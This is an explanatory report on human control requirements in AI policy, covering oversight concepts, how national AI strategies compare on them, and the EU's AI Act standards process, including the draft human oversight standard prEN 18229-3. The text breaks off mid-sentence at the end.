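# Human control requirements in AI policy, and why national strategies pair them with standards and regulation

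## What a human control requirement is

A human control requirement is any rule that a person must be able to understand, approve, change, stop or review what an AI system does. Governments, armies, regulators and standards bodies all write such rules, but they use different terms. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term "human oversight", meaning that a person watches a system in use and has the means to intervene. Data protection regulators look for "meaningful human involvement", meaning that a person actually made the decision rather than only passing on a machine's output. Without it, the decision counts as automated. Diplomats who negotiate over weapons use "meaningful human control" to mean human judgement over the use of force.

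Human control is one safeguard among several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, treats oversight as a deliberate safety layer within a larger system of risk management, because people watching a machine cannot catch everything. It also includes the risks of human intervention, such as the harm done when an overseer overrides a correct output.

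### Strategies, laws, standards and guidance

A statement about human control can be a legal duty or only an aim, depending on the document it appears in. It is an aim in a national AI strategy, which is a government document solely about AI that sets out aims and plans for the whole country. Canada published what most observers regard as the first in 2017, and *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counted 95 by the end of 2025. The paper divides a strategy into goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (the values it promises to respect in doing so). A principle of human control in a strategy does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. It may indicate what laws to expect, but Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments can agree on the same high-level language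 while choosing quite different ways to act on it.

A law binds those it names, and a regulator or court can enforce it. The AI Act divides its duties between organisations that build or sell a system (providers) and organisations that use it (deployers). Most of its human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which have extra obligations because of what people use them for.

A technical standard is a specification that members of a standards body have agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the example of ISO 26262, an international safety standard for car electronics, which the US government had not made compulsory. European law gives more force to harmonised standards. A firm that follows one is presumed to have met the legal duty that the standard covers.

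Guidance is advice from a public body, and it can carry more weight in practice than in law. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation announced in voluntary guidance on self-driving vehicles that federal rules would "no longer assume" a human driver. The guidance was not backed by statute, but Firlej and Taeihagh describe it as effectively the country's policy.

International texts also differ in whether they bind governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies, issues Decisions, which bind its members, and Recommendations, which do not. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is therefore a political commitment, which the other governments expect each adherent to do its best to carry out.

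### Who operates and who intervenes

People arguing about human control often get stuck on what "autonomous" means. Firlej and Taeihagh avoided this problem by reading US rules on weapons and road vehicles and asking who runs the system in normal operation and who steps in when something goes wrong. They identified five forms of control, shown here with examples mostly from road vehicles.

| Form of control | Who operates | Who intervenes | Everyday example |
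|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Person | Person | A driver steering an ordinary car |
| On the loop | System | Person | A safety driver in a self-driving test car, ready to take the wheel |
| Remote control | System or person | Person | An operator at a distant desk who takes over a driverless car when it gets stuck |
| Control by design | System | System or person | A driverless car that pulls over and stops when a sensor fails |
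| Control by "ethical code" | System | System | A car that follows rules, fixed in advance, for a crash it cannot avoid |

In the top three rows a person can act on the machine directly, while in the other two control lies mainly in what engineers, testers and lawyers did before anyone switched it on. The last row counts as control only in a loose sense, because nobody can approve, change or stop anything at the moment of the crash. Firlej and Taeihagh include it because somebody made a deliberate moral choice when writing the code.

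By 2018, American states had set different human control requirements for self-driving cars. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the driver's seat, prepared to take over. California accepted a remote operator with a two-way communication link to the car. Florida no longer required a human driver. None of the states that required a driver specified which driving tasks that person had to perform, or in what conditions.

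In the table, "in the loop" means constant hands-on operation. Most people who write about AI now use it to mean that the system does the work but cannot act until a person approves, like an email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press send. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, it can mean no more than a person labelling training data.

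*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, without whose contribution the process produces no effective output, from a person on the loop, who can prevent, change or override the result of a process that runs by default. A drafter can tell them apart by asking whether the process waits or continues when the person is absent. An older ten-step scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind, although the scale presents the difference as one more increment. A rule should therefore state what happens if the person does not respond.

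Some controls operate at times other than the moment of decision. The most common is review after the event, as when a shop manager reads last week's chatbot conversations and rewrites the bot's instructions. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does the same for its own setting, where people reviewed a system periodically. Such a review improves later answers, but it helps customers who have already been served only if someone has the power to reopen their cases. If the organisation holds a batch of decisions until the review is over, the reviewer can still stop a bad one before it takes effect.

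People can also set limits beforehand, as when a household caps what a shopping assistant may spend. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, where little else is possible because the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still adjust how sensitive the brakes are and revise the setting later. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input.

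The power to shut a system down is another form of human control. A supermarket manager who turns off a theft-detection camera after it has accused honest shoppers stops the correct alarms as well as the false ones, so this remedy works only if the shop can manage without the camera.

Each form of human control has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, underlies this rubber-stamping. Watching and intervening lets the work continue but relies on attention that fades. Setting objectives and checking overall results, which some writers call being "over the loop", works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining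 the forms according to what is at stake, for instance by monitoring everything and requiring individual approval above a certain sum of money.

### Where the requirement came from

The oldest form of human control requirement comes from European data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that rest solely on automated processing, and a 1995 directive had a similar rule. The rule is meant to protect people from having to accept decisions made without human involvement. Lawyers widely read the GDPR rule as requiring a person to review each such decision before it takes effect. The AI Act's oversight article, according to Baum and Laux, instead requires a person outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it. A bank whose loan officers weigh every refusal properly may therefore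 meet the GDPR rule even though nobody is watching for faults in the scoring system, which is the kind of oversight the AI Act's article covers.

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive was arguably the first official reference to human control, although it used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials thought "control" too restrictive. From about 2013, campaigners and a growing number of governments pressed for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The debate raised a problem that civilian rules later had to address. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, a US delegation told a UN expert group that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike is exercising little judgement, if any.

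Between 2018 and 2021, companies, professional bodies and governments published many sets of AI ethics principles. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) records the early part of this wave: a declaration by the world's data protection commissioners in 2018, the OECD principles in May 2019, and a month later a non-binding set from the G20 group of major economies, which drew on the OECD's and brought in China and Russia. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 such documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Human control of technology appeared in 69 per cent of them, the joint lowest share among the study's eight themes; fairness appeared in every document and privacy in 97 per cent. The human control category was broad, covering human review of automated decisions, the chance to opt out of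 them, and general statements that people should stay in charge.

The two texts with the widest government backing have since become reference points for national policy. Under the current OECD wording, revised in 2024, those who develop, deploy or operate AI should put safeguards in place "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner appropriate to the context and the state of the art. The 2019 version had "capacity for human determination". The revision also added that there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. In its summary of the change, the OECD describes people doing this "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words and doesn't specify who should have the power to intervene.

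UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, went into more detail in its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which is also non-binding. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Under its heading on human oversight and determination, states should ensure that legal and ethical responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. People may choose to hand over control in limited contexts, but the choice remains theirs, and as a rule they should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. Another passage calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death, or where its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. A third says that people with a complaint should have the option of taking it to a designated member of staff who can review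 and correct the decision. A legislator could turn that last passage into a statute with little rewriting, because it specifies who reviews the decision and what they can do, which the OECD wording does not. However, it sets no deadline and requires no record.

### Five questions to put to any requirement

What a drafter, a compliance officer and an inspector each need to know about a requirement comes down to five questions:

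1. What triggers the duty?
2. Who is the human?
3. What may that person do?
4. When do they act?
5. What proves that they did?

In a hypothetical benefits office, a system gives every new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the office stops payment on any claim that scores above 80 until a caseworker has looked at it. The office's policy is that "a human remains in the loop", which leaves all five questions unanswered.

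The trigger for human review might be the final refusal, but then the policy does not cover the weeks a family spends without money while its claim sits in the queue. The trigger might instead be the stopped payment or the scoring itself. This choice determines how many people the safeguard reaches. If review starts at a score of 80, someone the system wrongly let through with a score of 79 will never meet a caseworker.

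The human in a control requirement may not be the caseworker. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes the person who uses a system from the person who oversees it, though one person may do both. The caseworker uses the scores to settle claims. Somebody else, perhaps a small team trained in how such systems fail, may need to watch whether the scores are going wrong for a whole group of claimants, which nobody can see from one file. Its members need not be experts in benefits law.

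A policy can look sound but provide little human control if it gives people too little power to act. Their control depends on whether the caseworker can release the payment on their own authority or only recommend it to a manager, and whether they see the claimant's documents and the reasons for the score or just the number. It also depends on whether anyone can suspend the scoring if it starts flagging every claimant in one postcode.

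Timing also covers how long the reviewer has for each case. Suppose the system flags 600 claims a day and the office has four caseworkers, each with seven hours for the task. That leaves 2.8 minutes per claim, including the time it takes to open the file. No refusal goes out without a signature, but a caseworker with under three minutes has a strong reason to trust the score. Lowering the threshold to 70 would send more claims to review, which would make the human control look more extensive but, without more staff, make each review worse.

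Policies most easily leave out the question of how to prove that a person exercised control. If the office's log contains only a name and the word "approved", an inspector can establish only that somebody clicked a button. A more useful log records the score, the documents the caseworker opened, the time between opening the file and deciding, the decision and the reason for it. It should also record how often caseworkers departed from the score and what happened to those claims afterwards. Even then, an agreement rate of 99 per cent could mean that the scores are very good or that nobody reads the files. To find out which, the office would have to give some of the same claims to caseworkers who cannot see the score.

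## How far national AI strategies agree, and why

The evidence only partly supports the common belief that national AI strategies are converging on technical standards, human control and regulation. Almost every government promises to support research and to use AI ethically. Fewer than half plan new laws or regulations to reach their goals, and the largest comparison of strategies did not count promises of human control.

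### What the largest comparison counted

Faveri and Bhasin searched for AI strategies from 205 states, including some outside the UN. They excluded documents that were not publicly accessible or not in English, and kept every version of a strategy that a government had updated. This left 74 national strategies. They added three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

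They read every document to list recurring themes, then reread them all to see which themes appeared where. For each match, they copied the supporting words into a spreadsheet. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, was marked as supporting research partly because it mentions "training grants for AI and digital enabling technologies". Finally, they recorded each theme as 1 if it was present in a document and 0 if it was absent, and added up the results.

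| Theme | Where it appears in the strategy | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Legislative and regulatory effort | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
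| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

The human rights figure counts only strategies that make rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin coded rights as a principle separately, so a government that aims at growth and promises to respect rights along the way may not be among the 23. They also used two codes for legislation. "Fewer than 30" counts governments that present lawmaking as a means of carrying out the strategy, but not those that only state, as a principle, that AI needs a legal framework.

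The list of codes has no separate code for human control. The closest are "human-centric", which is a principle, and "human-centered AI", an approach with the sub-themes of safety, trustworthy development, and diversity. If one government wrote that a caseworker must approve every refusal of a benefit, and another wrote that AI should serve humanity, a coder using this list would probably file both under "human-centric", and readers could not distinguish them from the totals.

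The codebook lists standards both as a principle and as an approach, but the approach also covers certification and "other softer approaches". *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026), a conference paper comparing the strategies of 25 countries from 2018 to mid-2025, gives a better idea of what governments mean when they mention standards. It reports sharp differences over standards and over making hardware at home. A minority of governments openly want to lead, while most defer to existing international standards. Two strategies can therefore both mention standards even if one government intends to write them and the other to follow them.

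### Being alike and becoming more alike

Policy convergence is the tendency of policies in different countries to become more alike over time. The political scientists Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill, on whose work Faveri and Bhasin draw, add that convergence requires countries to start from different positions and move towards a common one. Of the 74 strategies, 71 are alike on research, but this shows convergence only if the early strategies differed more than the later ones. Governments may have agreed about research from the beginning.

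The uneven spread of the documents across years makes this hard to settle. Eighteen of the 74 strategies come from 2019, but only three come from 2017 and five from 2018, so yearly totals for any theme rise and fall with the number of strategies published. Percentages would not help much, because in a year with three documents, a single one moves the result by 33 points. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem, but report that explainability and reliability became noticeably more common as principles after 2020, which is closer to convergence in the strict sense.

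Two of the 74 strategies picked at random would match on research support 92 per cent of the time, because nearly all of them include it. They would match on national security 67 per cent of the time, mostly because both would leave it out. Faveri and Bhasin treat security as an area of divergence, although 59 of the strategies omit it. They suggest that governments may keep the subject for separate defence strategies, which would make the omission another form of agreement. Governments are more divided on human rights goals, where two strategies would match 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent if the strategies were evenly split.

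Coding a topic only as present or absent also gives one sentence about ethics the same weight as a chapter with a budget. The restriction to English leaves out some strategies. The list of countries marks 20 as written in another language, including those of Argentina, Chile, Indonesia and Taiwan, but Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 for this reason.

### Where other studies disagree

Other researchers have measured how much space each strategy gives to a subject. In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) examined 31 strategies and identified 13 functions that governments take on, including ethics, regulation, funding and data. They grouped these into development, control and promotion. "Control" here means state regulation of AI, not a person's ability to stop a system.

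All 31 strategies covered three themes, development, control and promotion, but in different proportions. Post-Soviet and East Asian governments gave most weight to development, with the state closely involved in innovation. EU governments gave most weight to control. Britain, the United States and Ireland favoured promotion, with private companies taking the lead.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, reached a different result for the EU. They took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from a policy database that they co-founded and scored it on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The countries fell into four clusters, and EU members turned up in all of them:

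- France and Germany were in a cluster that leans towards ethics and regulation, with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.
- Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden were in a growth-oriented cluster with the United States, Britain and Brazil.
- Estonia, Greece and Lithuania joined China, India and Japan in a cluster that stresses the economy and public services.
- Finland and Cyprus were in a small group whose strategies touch only lightly on any of the eight themes.

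Both studies group Britain, the United States and Ireland together, but they disagree about whether EU membership predicts what a government writes in its AI strategy. Timing may explain the disagreement, though this has not been tested. Papyshev and Yarime published in January 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. A member state that updated its strategy after the Act would have had less reason to discuss domestic regulation, because the EU had already legislated.

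Faveri and Bhasin found EU members closely aligned on regulation. This can be consistent with the scattered clusters, because France and Denmark can both score a 1 for mentioning regulation while giving it very different amounts of space. A finding that countries "agree on regulation" therefore means different things depending on whether the researchers counted mentions or measured emphasis.

A country's place in these comparisons also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States and point out that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country differently. Even the number of countries with a strategy depends on the definition. Radu counts more than 80 by mid-2025, while Faveri and Bhasin count 95 at the end of that year.

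None of these researchers set out to look for human control. Saheb (2024) came across it using a different method in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*. Saheb ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, on 57 government documents on ethical AI from 24 countries and two regional groupings. Saheb then named and interpreted the resulting 19 groups by reading the underlying passages.

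Human control came up in two of the topics. On human autonomy, governments wrote that AI systems should not become fully autonomous and should remain under human supervision. On machine-assisted decisions, they said that people must accept responsibility for what automated systems decide, and that officials should avoid using such systems to make legal decisions, with exceptions for some administrative decisions that need no human judgement.

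This is good evidence that governments write about human control when they write about ethics, but poor evidence of how many national strategies contain it, because Saheb selected only English-language documents on ethics. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) reports local researchers' assessments of 138 countries in 19 areas, one of which is "human oversight and determination". Its scores cover laws, guidelines and the work of universities and charities as well as strategies, so they measure more than the content of national strategies.

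For now, the OECD and UNESCO recommendations are stronger evidence that governments agree on human control than any count of national strategies, because governments formally adopted the recommendations' wording.

### Why the same promises recur

Research on policy convergence, much of it about environmental rules, proposes several causes. These causes lead to different expectations about which countries should have similar policies, and when.

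| Cause | How it works | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Binding harmonisation | Governments accept a shared law and adjust to it | Similarity among the countries it binds, on the subjects it covers, from about the time they agree it |
| Competition for markets | Governments change their rules to attract investment or keep access to a large market | Changes to rules that cost companies money, looser or stricter depending on which market matters most |
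| Copying and shared forums | Officials borrow from earlier strategies or from texts agreed in international bodies | Shared wording, with later documents resembling earlier ones even where no law obliges them to |
| Similar problems met separately | Governments face the same technology and reach similar answers alone | Similar subjects but little shared wording, even between governments with no contact |

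In the EU, binding law appears to bring national strategies into line. Malta, for example, updated its strategy to fit the AI Act, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Member states agree most with the European Commission on regulation and economic aims, and least on diversity and inclusion, which the Commission emphasises but most national strategies do not.

But Faveri and Bhasin treat a 2025 plan as the EU's current regional strategy, and cite Ireland's 2024 strategy as one example of a member state echoing the Commission. Ireland's strategy came first, so it cannot have copied that plan. Both may draw on a 2018 EU plan, or the Commission may have adopted ideas that were already common among member states.

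The African Union has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its members' strategies match the continental strategy more closely than national strategies in the other two regions match their regional ones. Only two national goals were missing from the continental document. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. The African Union may also have based the continental strategy on what its members already wanted. Publication dates and drafts could help distinguish between these explanations.

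Governments in the Nordic-Baltic region share values such as ethics and democracy, but only ten of the approaches that Faveri and Bhasin coded appear in both the regional strategy and the national ones. Close contact between neighbours evidently does not guarantee similar plans. Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states also belong to the EU. A low match with the Nordic-Baltic strategy and a high match with the EU document may therefore reflect how detailed each text is more than how governments influence each other.

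The clearest signs of copying involve UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Adams and colleagues found that countries built their capacity for responsible AI mainly through the recommendation, and that most scored well on international cooperation by citing their adoption of it. They also describe how Palestine drafted an AI ethics code for Arab countries based on the UNESCO text, so the ideas can be traced from one document to the next. The recommendation has a section on human oversight, which makes it a likely route by which human control reached governments that had never debated it.

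There is less evidence for the other two causes, competition between governments and similar problems that each government met separately. Fifty-nine strategies aim to make their country an AI leader, so governments clearly have rivals in mind, but this does not show that competition changed their rules. The US executive order of January 2025 is a better candidate, because it rescinded earlier AI directives and removed regulatory barriers in the name of American dominance. Radu's comparison fits the second cause. All 25 governments were dealing with retraining, data governance and the environmental effects of AI, and they came up with different solutions.

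Several causes could shape the same document. A finance ministry might take its research chapter from a rival country's strategy and its ethics chapter from UNESCO, then add a page on regulation because the AI Act requires changes at home. Faveri and Bhasin say the causes have been little studied, and nobody appears to have tested them against each other for national AI strategies. To do so properly, researchers would need to trace borrowed passages, compare governments that joined a forum with similar ones that did not, and ask officials which documents they consulted as they wrote.

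### Cheap promises and ethics washing

There is also a political explanation for why human control recurs in national strategies: it costs little to promise and few people will oppose it. A minister who promises that people will stay in control of AI doesn't have to find money for it right away, as they would for a research fund. The costs come later, when an agency has to hire reviewers or a company has to slow down a process it had automated. Groups with different interests can also interpret the promise differently. A trade union can take it to mean that jobs are safe, while a software company can take it to mean only that someone must click an "approve" button.

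If this is right, countries should make many promises but few binding rules. No study has tested that for human control. The nearest evidence covers responsible AI in general and comes from the second edition of the index by Adams's organisation, which assessed 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active. Of 215 recent frameworks on AI, 164 were non-binding. While 58 per cent of countries had some framework on transparency and explainability, only 18 per cent required their own government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses.

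African governments had written more about the ethics and sustainability of AI than about any other area, but had put only about 20 per cent of those frameworks into practice, compared with about 66 per cent for labour and skills. This gap could mean that governments find ethical promises easy to make but awkward to keep, or simply that running training courses is easier than supervising AI. A ministry can start a course with the staff it has, whereas supervision may require a new regulator, a statute and engineers it cannot afford.

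Governments tend to endorse agreeable language on AI, but there are important exceptions. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed at a summit in Paris.

Faveri and Bhasin use a harsher term, ethics washing, for ethical language that a government adopts without matching commitments. They base the warning on their finding that 68 strategies endorse ethical use, while much smaller numbers mention dignity, inclusion or human rights goals. These totals show that the language is often thin, but they can't show that a government never intended to act on it. Showing that would require comparing each strategy with what the government did afterwards.

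A government may also require human control outside its AI strategy. Adams and colleagues record that Croatia amended its labour law in 2022 to give digital platform workers rights based on a binding human-in-the-loop principle for automated decisions. Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain Croatia's AI strategy, so the country is not among their 74, and anyone who judged it by their totals would miss this requirement.

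This defence doesn't work for every country. In most of the 138 countries that Adams and colleagues examined, the national strategy was the main government framework for AI, and sometimes the only one. Most of those strategies were unenforceable. If no statute or regulator backs a strategy, people may have only a vague promise of human control.

### Checking a promise for commitment

Readers can test any passage in a strategy by looking for four things:

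- **A named body.** Someone specific has to do the work and answer for it. "The government" is too broad, because every ministry can assume that another one is responsible.
- **An instrument.** This is the means of acting, such as a statute, a procurement rule, a grant scheme or a standard that suppliers must meet.
- **A deadline.** It should be a date on which an outsider could say that the government is late.
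- **Money.** There should be a sum, or at least a budget from which it will come.

Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 mainly aims to promote AI across the economy over the next ten years, with a focus on technological sovereignty and public trust (Aldane, 2026, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*).

As stated, the aim meets none of the four conditions, which is normal for the opening statement of a strategy. It belongs to the Government of Canada as a whole, not to a named body. It specifies no instrument, since a government can "drive" the use of AI with tax relief, training, public contracts or speeches. Ten years is a planning period, and nobody could call the government late before 2036. The aim also includes no sum of money. The next step is to search the chapters that follow for the missing parts.

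Canada's AI strategy runs to 50 pages, but Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that opposition Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details". According to that report, the strategy is especially weak on deadlines. A company preparing for new rules in Canada would learn from it which subjects interest the government, but would have little basis for deciding when to hire a compliance team.

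Other passages meet the test in part. The line about training grants in Spain's strategy includes a policy instrument, and a grant implies money, but it includes no amount, awarding body or closing date. If those details appeared elsewhere in the document or in the budget, the promise would be fairly solid.

Promises about human control tend to be harder to check, because they describe a state of affairs and not something a government will do. Consider two hypothetical versions of the same promise:

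- "AI in public services will remain under meaningful human control."
- "By 31 December 2027 the Ministry of Social Affairs will issue binding rules under which a caseworker must review every proposed refusal of a benefit before it takes effect. The government has set aside 4 million euros a year for the extra staff."

The second version meets all four conditions, while the first meets none. No event could show that the government had broken the first. Under the second, a journalist could call the ministry in January 2028 and ask for the rules, and an opposition politician could ask whether 4 million euros pays for enough caseworkers. If each caseworker costs 50,000 euros a year, the money pays for 80. With 400,000 proposed refusals a year, each would have to review 5,000, or about 23 per working day.

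Even a passage that meets all four conditions is only a plan, and the same government or the next can drop it. The American order of January 2025 shows how quickly a new administration can withdraw its predecessor's directives. Readers may want to check a strategy's date, whether a later document has replaced it, and whether parliament has passed the law or budget it depends on.

The commitment check is also narrower than the five questions about triggers, people, powers, timing and proof. It shows only whether a government has bound itself to do something, and a government can bind itself to a weak rule. The second version above has a clear trigger, a named reviewer and a fixed moment for the review. But it does not let the caseworker overturn a refusal, and a signature on each file would prove compliance.

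## Choosing between law, technical standards and guidance

Policies often combine regulation, technical standards and human control because each has a different role. A law states the result that legislators want, a technical standard describes how to achieve it, and a person handles the cases that nobody foresaw when writing the law or the standard.

In the hypothetical benefits office, a statute might forbid stopping anyone's payment because of a fault in the fraud score. Legislators can't sensibly design the caseworker's screen, so a standard might require it to show the reasons for a score and include a button that releases the payment. If a claimant then receives a year's back pay in one month, the system might treat it as hidden income. Neither the statute nor the standard mentions back pay, but a caseworker who reads the payslip can see what happened and release the money.

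Since 1985, the EU has organised much of its product law under the "New Approach", in which legislation sets only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical details, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act uses the same method.

The arrangement also lets each body pass on the difficult job of deciding what human oversight requires. Legislators can demand "appropriate" oversight and leave a standards committee to define it. The committee can leave the definition to the organisation that uses the system, which can leave it to a caseworker who has less than three minutes per file.

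### What each instrument is good for

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, and warns that one kind of policy instrument cannot simply replace another. A legislature may impose a duty and leave later rules to set out how it works in practice. Guidance can be more detailed than a statute, but a firm that ignores it may face no penalty.

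| Instrument | Who writes it | What happens to a firm that ignores it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Penalties or court action, if the statute provides for them | Slow to pass and amend |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | It must prove in another way that it meets the law | Outsiders see little of the drafting |
| International standard | Bodies such as ISO and IEC | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | May not fit local law |
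| Procurement rule | Public buyer | It loses the contract | Reaches only firms that sell to the state |
| Guidance | Regulator or ministry | Usually nothing | Gives the people affected no right to enforce |

Statutes are usually the best choice for enforcement. A claimant who wants to overturn a wrong refusal needs a right that a court or regulator will uphold. But not every statute carries penalties. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

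Guidance is the quickest of the three to write and change, but it can also go out of date quickly. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has produced a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive. It refers readers to a draft European standard that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but the drafting committee has since split that draft into three.

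The standards for the AI Act have not been quicker to produce than the Act itself, although standards are supposed to be quicker than laws. The Act took a little over three years to go from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The Commission first requested standards for it in May 2023, and a little over three years later, in August 2026, the human oversight standard was still a draft that had just reached public comment in Germany.

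Technical standards can draw on more expertise than law can. Few parliaments employ people who can specify how fast an overseer must be able to stop a machine, or how to test whether its users trust it too much. Many of the people with these skills work for the companies that will have to comply.

A standard can save small firms from working out what a vague duty means, but they have to buy it first. The German standards body, DIN, sells the human oversight draft from 105.20 euros. Ten documents at that price, one for each area in which the Commission has requested standards, would cost about 1,050 euros. For most firms this is much less than the wages of the staff who apply them, so a standard's length and complexity probably matter more than its price.

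A company that sells in many countries would prefer one international standard, because it could design and document its product once. This works only if each country's authorities accept the standard. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and decided it was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's quality management requirement. It found that the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and that their management systems have different aims.

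A drafter can combine these instruments. For the benefits office, the statute should contain what a claimant may need to enforce, such as the right to a review before a refusal takes effect and the reviewer's power to overturn it. Details that engineers can test, such as what the log records, belong in a standard. Advice that will change with experience, such as how to train reviewers, belongs in guidance. If the office buys its system, it can also write the standard into the contract, which makes an otherwise voluntary standard binding on that supplier.

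### How a European harmonised standard is made

Most of the AI Act's standards come from CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A standard passes through these stages before a company can rely on it in law:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for a standard, and CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced the one from 2023. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, and expires on 28 February 2027. The standards on human oversight must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14", the AI Act's article on the subject.
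2. **Drafting.** National standards bodies appoint experts, who write the text. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of technical detail.
3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies publish the draft for comment and say whether they support it.
4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they skip this vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. Several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.
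5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies can use it, but it does not yet have any special legal effect.
6. **Citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
7. **Reliance.** The presumption of compliance now applies to providers who follow the standard. Others may still prove compliance in some other way.

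Before relying on a standard, a compliance officer should read its Annex Z, which matches clauses of the standard to articles of the Act. The annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. If a standard covered the power to override an output but not the power to stop the system, following it would create no presumption of conformity with the Act's requirement on stopping.

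The quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the procedure. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements, but must separately show that people can oversee its product.

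### Where the standards stood at the end of 2026

prEN 18229-3, the standard that will matter most for human oversight in the EU, was still a draft in autumn 2026. Its public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October, according to DIN. If the national bodies skip the formal vote, comments from that enquiry will not change the first edition.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German enquiry closed in October 2026 |
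| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance for human oversight | Still in development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published in 2023 |
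| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks | Published in 2023; voluntary |

The human oversight draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings that bear on all five questions about a human control requirement:

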